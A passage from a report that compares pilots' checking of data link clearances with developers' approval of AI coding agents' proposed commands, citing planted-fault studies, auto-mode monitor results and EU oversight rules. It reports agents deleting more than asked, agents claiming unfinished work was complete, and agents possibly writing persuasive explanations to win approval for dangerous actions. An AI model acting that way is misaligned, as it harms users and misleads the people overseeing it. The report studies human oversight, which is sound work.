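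As an interim measure, IFALPA had proposed that pilots query any change of altitude they had not requested. This might have stopped the climb in 2017, but controllers often have good reasons for moving an aircraft, so pilots would have queried many sound clearances too. An automatic check of the time creates much less extra work, but it is not perfect. Aircraft clock errors caused ten of the 101 rejections in New Zealand. The Central Reporting Agency's *Future Air Navigation System (FANS) Problem Report (PR) Briefing* (2026) also describes an Airbus A320 that rejected a message as more than five minutes late only 51 seconds after the controller sent it. The equipment had miscalculated the delay because the message crossed midnight.

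### Recent errors with data link clearances

A controller's slip caused a more dangerous climb on 21 June 2025. According to AeroInside's *United B772 and Fedex B772 over Atlantic on Jun 21st 2025*, the controller sent a United Airlines Boeing 777 a data link clearance to fly direct to a point and accidentally included a climb from 34,000 to 36,000 feet. The controller noticed at once and told the crew by voice to disregard the message. The crew still followed the written clearance and began to climb about two minutes later, reaching 34,500 feet before descending. The aircraft came too close to a FedEx aircraft, and the United crew reported an alert from their collision-avoidance equipment.

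Errors in loading clearances have attracted more official attention. In December 2024, the Gander control centre in Canada, which handles much of the North Atlantic traffic, began using data link to send new routes to flights it could not clear on their filed routes. Crews are supposed to check the new route, load it into the flight management computer and accept it. About five minutes later, they receive a message asking them to confirm the assigned route.

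The FAA's *InFO 26005* (2026), a notice to aircraft operators, warns that crews have been answering this second message before loading the whole new route. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that these crews had often already told the controller they would comply. The computer then sends back the old route, and the controller receives an alert that the aircraft is not following its clearance. Crews have also misread a clearance to a point along a new route as permission to fly straight there.

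NBAA reports that Gander recorded 475 lateral errors in 2025, 71% more than the year before. Some of the increase probably reflects a real deterioration, but Gander had also started sending a new kind of message, which gave crews more opportunities to make this sort of mistake. Without the number of route messages sent each year, we can't tell whether a crew had become more likely to get any given message wrong.

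Some mistakes come from the loading function itself. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), sent to aircraft operators in the US data link programme, warns that some flight management computers choose the wrong waypoint when two in their database have the same name. In certain other cases, the screen shows a load button for a clearance that changes only the arrival route, but pressing it does not load the arrival. The message includes an instruction to load it manually.

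These are implementation conflicts. The missing arrival is a kind that Olson and Sarter's pilots found easier to catch, but it still causes enough trouble for L3Harris to issue a reminder. Incident reports may also overrepresent such mistakes, because controllers notice when an aircraft fails to follow its new route, while a silent deletion may have no visible effect on most flights.

L3Harris also describes an error that none of the experiments allowed for, in which some Airbus pilots changed course without a clearance. They had sent a request to the controller, and after seven and a half minutes the screen alternated between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY", which they took to mean that the controller had approved the request.

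In an older case, described in the Central Reporting Agency's 2018 briefing, a crew over the Atlantic logged on to a company's data link test service instead of the control centre. They asked to climb from 40,000 to 43,000 feet, the test service sent a clearance, and they climbed. The clearance was exactly what they had asked for, so they could have caught the error only by noticing who had sent it, not by checking its content against their plans.

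Such reports are good evidence that these failures happen to working crews with certified equipment. They also suggest that the experiments planted too narrow a range of faults. But they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people report selectively and seldom mention faults they caught easily. Investigators also can't always follow up the reports they receive. In its 2026 briefing, the Central Reporting Agency describes a US Marine Corps crew that accepted a route and then appeared to have skipped one of its waypoints. The agency closed the case because it had no contact details for the operator.

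### Data that would give a true failure rate

To calculate how often operators miss faults, researchers need to know how many faulty proposals the operators received, including those they refused and those they approved without consequences. They also need to know how many sound proposals the operators received and how many of those they refused. Incident reports cover only some of the faulty proposals.

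Data link logs already contain much of the missing information, including each message, the times it was sent and received, and the pilot's answer. Researchers could take a random sample of clearances and have experienced controllers and pilots judge whether each was sound, without telling them how the crew answered. Recordings from the aircraft would show what the onboard computer loaded and what the aircraft did next.

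The sample would have to be large. If one message in 1,000 is faulty, 10,000 messages will contain about ten faults. If crews miss five, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 24% to 76%, which is wider than the interval from 30 pilots in a simulator. With 100,000 messages and 50 misses out of 100 faults, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. That is a lot to judge by hand, but Airways New Zealand sent 345,049 messages in 18 months, so a single control centre could provide enough.

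Late messages would be easier to study first, because a computer can identify them from the times alone. About 229,000 of New Zealand's messages went to aircraft that were not Airbuses. If they were late as often as the others, about 200 arrived after the five-minute limit. On Boeing aircraft with a working monitor, the pilots would have seen a warning with these messages, and their answers would show how often they accepted a message they should have queried under the rules. Comparing these pilots with crews whose aircraft had no monitor would show how much the warning helped.

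Many of the late messages to Airbus aircraft concerned radio frequencies or the handover to another centre, and a pilot might treat an instruction to climb more carefully. Lateness also depended heavily on the equipment. About 4% of messages sent by long-range high-frequency radio arrived too late, compared with 0.03% of those sent through the Inmarsat satellites. Researchers would need to compare crews who received similar messages over similar connections.

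Airlines could use their pilots' regular simulator training to study faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real operations. Each crew would meet one planted fault, at an unpredictable point in an otherwise normal flight, with their usual equipment and a real colleague. The same sessions would include plenty of sound clearances, so researchers could also count wrong refusals. With 1,000 crews and a miss rate near 50%, the uncertainty would be about three percentage points either way. The pilots would still know they were in a simulator, but each result would at least come from a crew's response to a first failure.

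## Do the findings carry over to people who approve the actions of AI agents?

Some software developers now approve dozens or even hundreds of proposals a day from AI agents. These are programs, built on language models, that use other software to carry out a task in many steps. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, it will search the files, edit some of them, run the program and try again. Before some of these steps, it stops and waits for the developer's permission. This is management by consent much as Billings described it.

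### How an agent asks

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default it asked before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as to delete a folder). Other agents ask less often. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that can operate a web browser, lets people edit its plan before it starts and asks again before an action it cannot undo.

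*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval prompts across products. Most show only the raw command on a single line. Some agents preview their changes to a file or describe a plan in words, which gives the approver much more information, but they rarely do this for individual commands.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions, and the agent goes ahead unless that model blocks it. For the user, this is closer to management by exception. Manual approval returns if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic justified the change partly by how badly people had done when the agent asked for their approval.

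### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve 97% too. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though a developer can also reject a safe plan to get a different one, as the Shannon controllers did with advisories.

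Anthropic also ran an experiment with planted faults. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

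Sampling error is small, about two percentage points either way. It's less certain that the testers behaved like developers at work, because they were not using their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The company does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

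The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people with other work to do were worse at catching a late failure than an early one. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who read least, which would explain some of the decline.

The results also roughly indicate how much a person would add as a second check. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. So they did worse on the commands that the model missed, which are the ones a second check would need to catch.

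Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence about consent, because users could choose their mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

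### Wrong commands and hidden effects

The planted commands resemble goal conflicts because the testers could see the fault in the text of the proposal, without having to predict a side effect. Similarly, Olson and Sarter's pilots only had to compare the target altitude of a proposed "descent" with the altitude on display to see that the target was higher. Both groups approved proposals whose faults they could have seen, so the parallel with aviation is fairly good here.

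The parallel is weaker when the developer's own instruction is wrong. Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete a table of customer records, forgetting that the billing program still uses it. The agent proposes the deletion and the developer approves it. A pilot can catch a controller's mistake, but here the developer who made the mistake is also the person reviewing it.

Developers know what they want an agent to do, whereas pilots often don't know why a controller has changed their route. This should help developers notice when an agent has misunderstood. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About two in three said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, and about half said they did when it changed more than they had asked. These answers cover only the problems that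 developers noticed.

An approval prompt can show a command accurately but leave out an important effect. This resembles an implementation conflict, such as the runway change that also deletes altitude limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

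Agents can also go beyond what the user meant. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Olson and Sarter's pilots most often missed this kind of fault, in which the system does more than its user expects.

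These cases show that the same kind of fault occurs with agents, but they don't show how often people approve it. None of these studies compared commands whose harm was visible with commands whose harm was hidden.

The closest test involved finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent whose code was sometimes wrong. Participants easily found the fault when an automatic check failed. When faulty code passed the check, they fixed only 28 of 71 programs (39%). For 34 of the 43 programs they did not fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

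Most of the participants who missed these faults had looked for problems, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check. But in 23 cases their extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example, which tested nothing new. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the fault, but in five of those they did not recognise it. The pilots who looked at a false mode label and noticed nothing wrong had a similar problem.

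Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that some working developers take the same shortcut with automatic checks, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. But reviewing finished code is easier in one way than approving a command, because the reviewer can run the code to see what it does.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the difference may not be reliable.

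### Plans and explanations

An agent can explain itself in ordinary language, which should help an approver. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new display helped people judge answers that the agent Magentic-UI had researched on the web. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The original display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

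Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The first two rows of the table are counts worked out from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
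| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new display therefore removed two wrong refusals but no missed faults. With 24 wrong answers per display, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The rise in confidence is more worrying. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since a tick appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it was not. Layton's pilots had a similar problem when they checked the computer's route against the forecast the computer had used to choose it.

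Plans have a related weakness, because a sensible plan can still go wrong in the details. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that someone who approves only the plan cannot catch an error in a later command.

Approving a plan may still prevent harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around plans, but people's success at intervening once a problem was visible did not improve as much. So plans seem to have helped mainly by changing what the agents did.

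Some studies are more encouraging. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people used an agent that let them take part in each step, and they found errors that a review at the end would have missed. Similarly, Dao and colleagues found that pilots who helped choose a route answered questions about the traffic faster.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on pages designed to manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but may also lead them to reject actions they should approve. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page, much as pilots given a suggested route looked less closely at the alternatives.

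### Hurry and habit

Software practitioners report checking less when they are busy. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said that they sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning, or skip it, because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. This agrees with Olson and Sarter's result on time pressure, but the evidence is self-reported, and none of these studies varied the time available to approvers.

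Experience also changes how people supervise. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users are therefore moving from management by consent towards management by exception, as the surveyed pilots said they would under high workload.

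That doesn't necessarily mean users have become complacent. According to Anthropic's analysis in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some may simply be changing a default setting to suit themselves. The higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that they catch more faults either, because nobody knows how many there were to catch.

Being careful about code does not seem to make developers much more careful about actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). Knowing about the risk may not cause carelessness,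 but it evidently isn't enough to prevent it, just as knowing the rule did not keep pilots from breaking it when they shut down an engine after a false fire warning.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People who approve an agent's actions usually have more time than pilots, who may have to decide while aircraft are converging. The agent waits while a developer reads a command or looks up what it does, and the main harm from delay is that less work gets done.

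Many of an agent's actions are also easy to reverse. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo a bad edit after reviewing it. Asking for consent before such edits has little benefit, and auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. But an agent can't take back a message that the recipient has read, and a deleted database may be impossible to recover. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts and trial runs where possible, and that people preview or approve high-impact actions.

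The number of requests makes it harder to review an agent's actions carefully. A developer would need nearly two hours a day to review 200 prompts at about 34 seconds each, the time Martin and colleagues' crews spent on a data link message. An agent can also propose any command or program, whereas a clearance contains a few standard elements, such as an altitude or a route. A primer from the Social Science Research Council adds that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone intervenes.

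Pilots and controllers need licences and regular training, but anyone can approve an agent's actions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating may not replace knowledge of the work.

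The biggest difference is that an agent writes its own explanations of what it is doing, and these can be false. The machines in the aviation experiments could give wrong or incomplete information, but it wasn't worded to win approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Such claims may be honest mistakes, but they still mislead the approver.

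Anthropic does not let the model behind auto mode read the agent's explanations, because an agent could produce persuasive reasons for a dangerous action. In Anthropic's tests, the model did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. A human approver usually sees the explanation, and may have little else to judge by if the command is hard to understand. None of these user studies tested people against an agent that strategically misdescribed its actions, and the aviation results can't show how people would respond to one.

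### What the rules ask of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

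An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 14 will not cover most of the approvals described here.

The Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that groups systems by how much they take over, from assisting a person, to working with a person as a team, to advanced automation. The agency also asks designers to give users explanations that are clear, relevant and early enough to be useful.

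Both sets of rules address causes of missed faults, but a supplier could provide warnings and explanations without making people better at catching faults. The developers who knew about security problems were no more careful, and the better display of an agent's work made people more confident in wrong answers. Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes testing oversight by its results, including how often people detect a problem, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they can restore a safe state.
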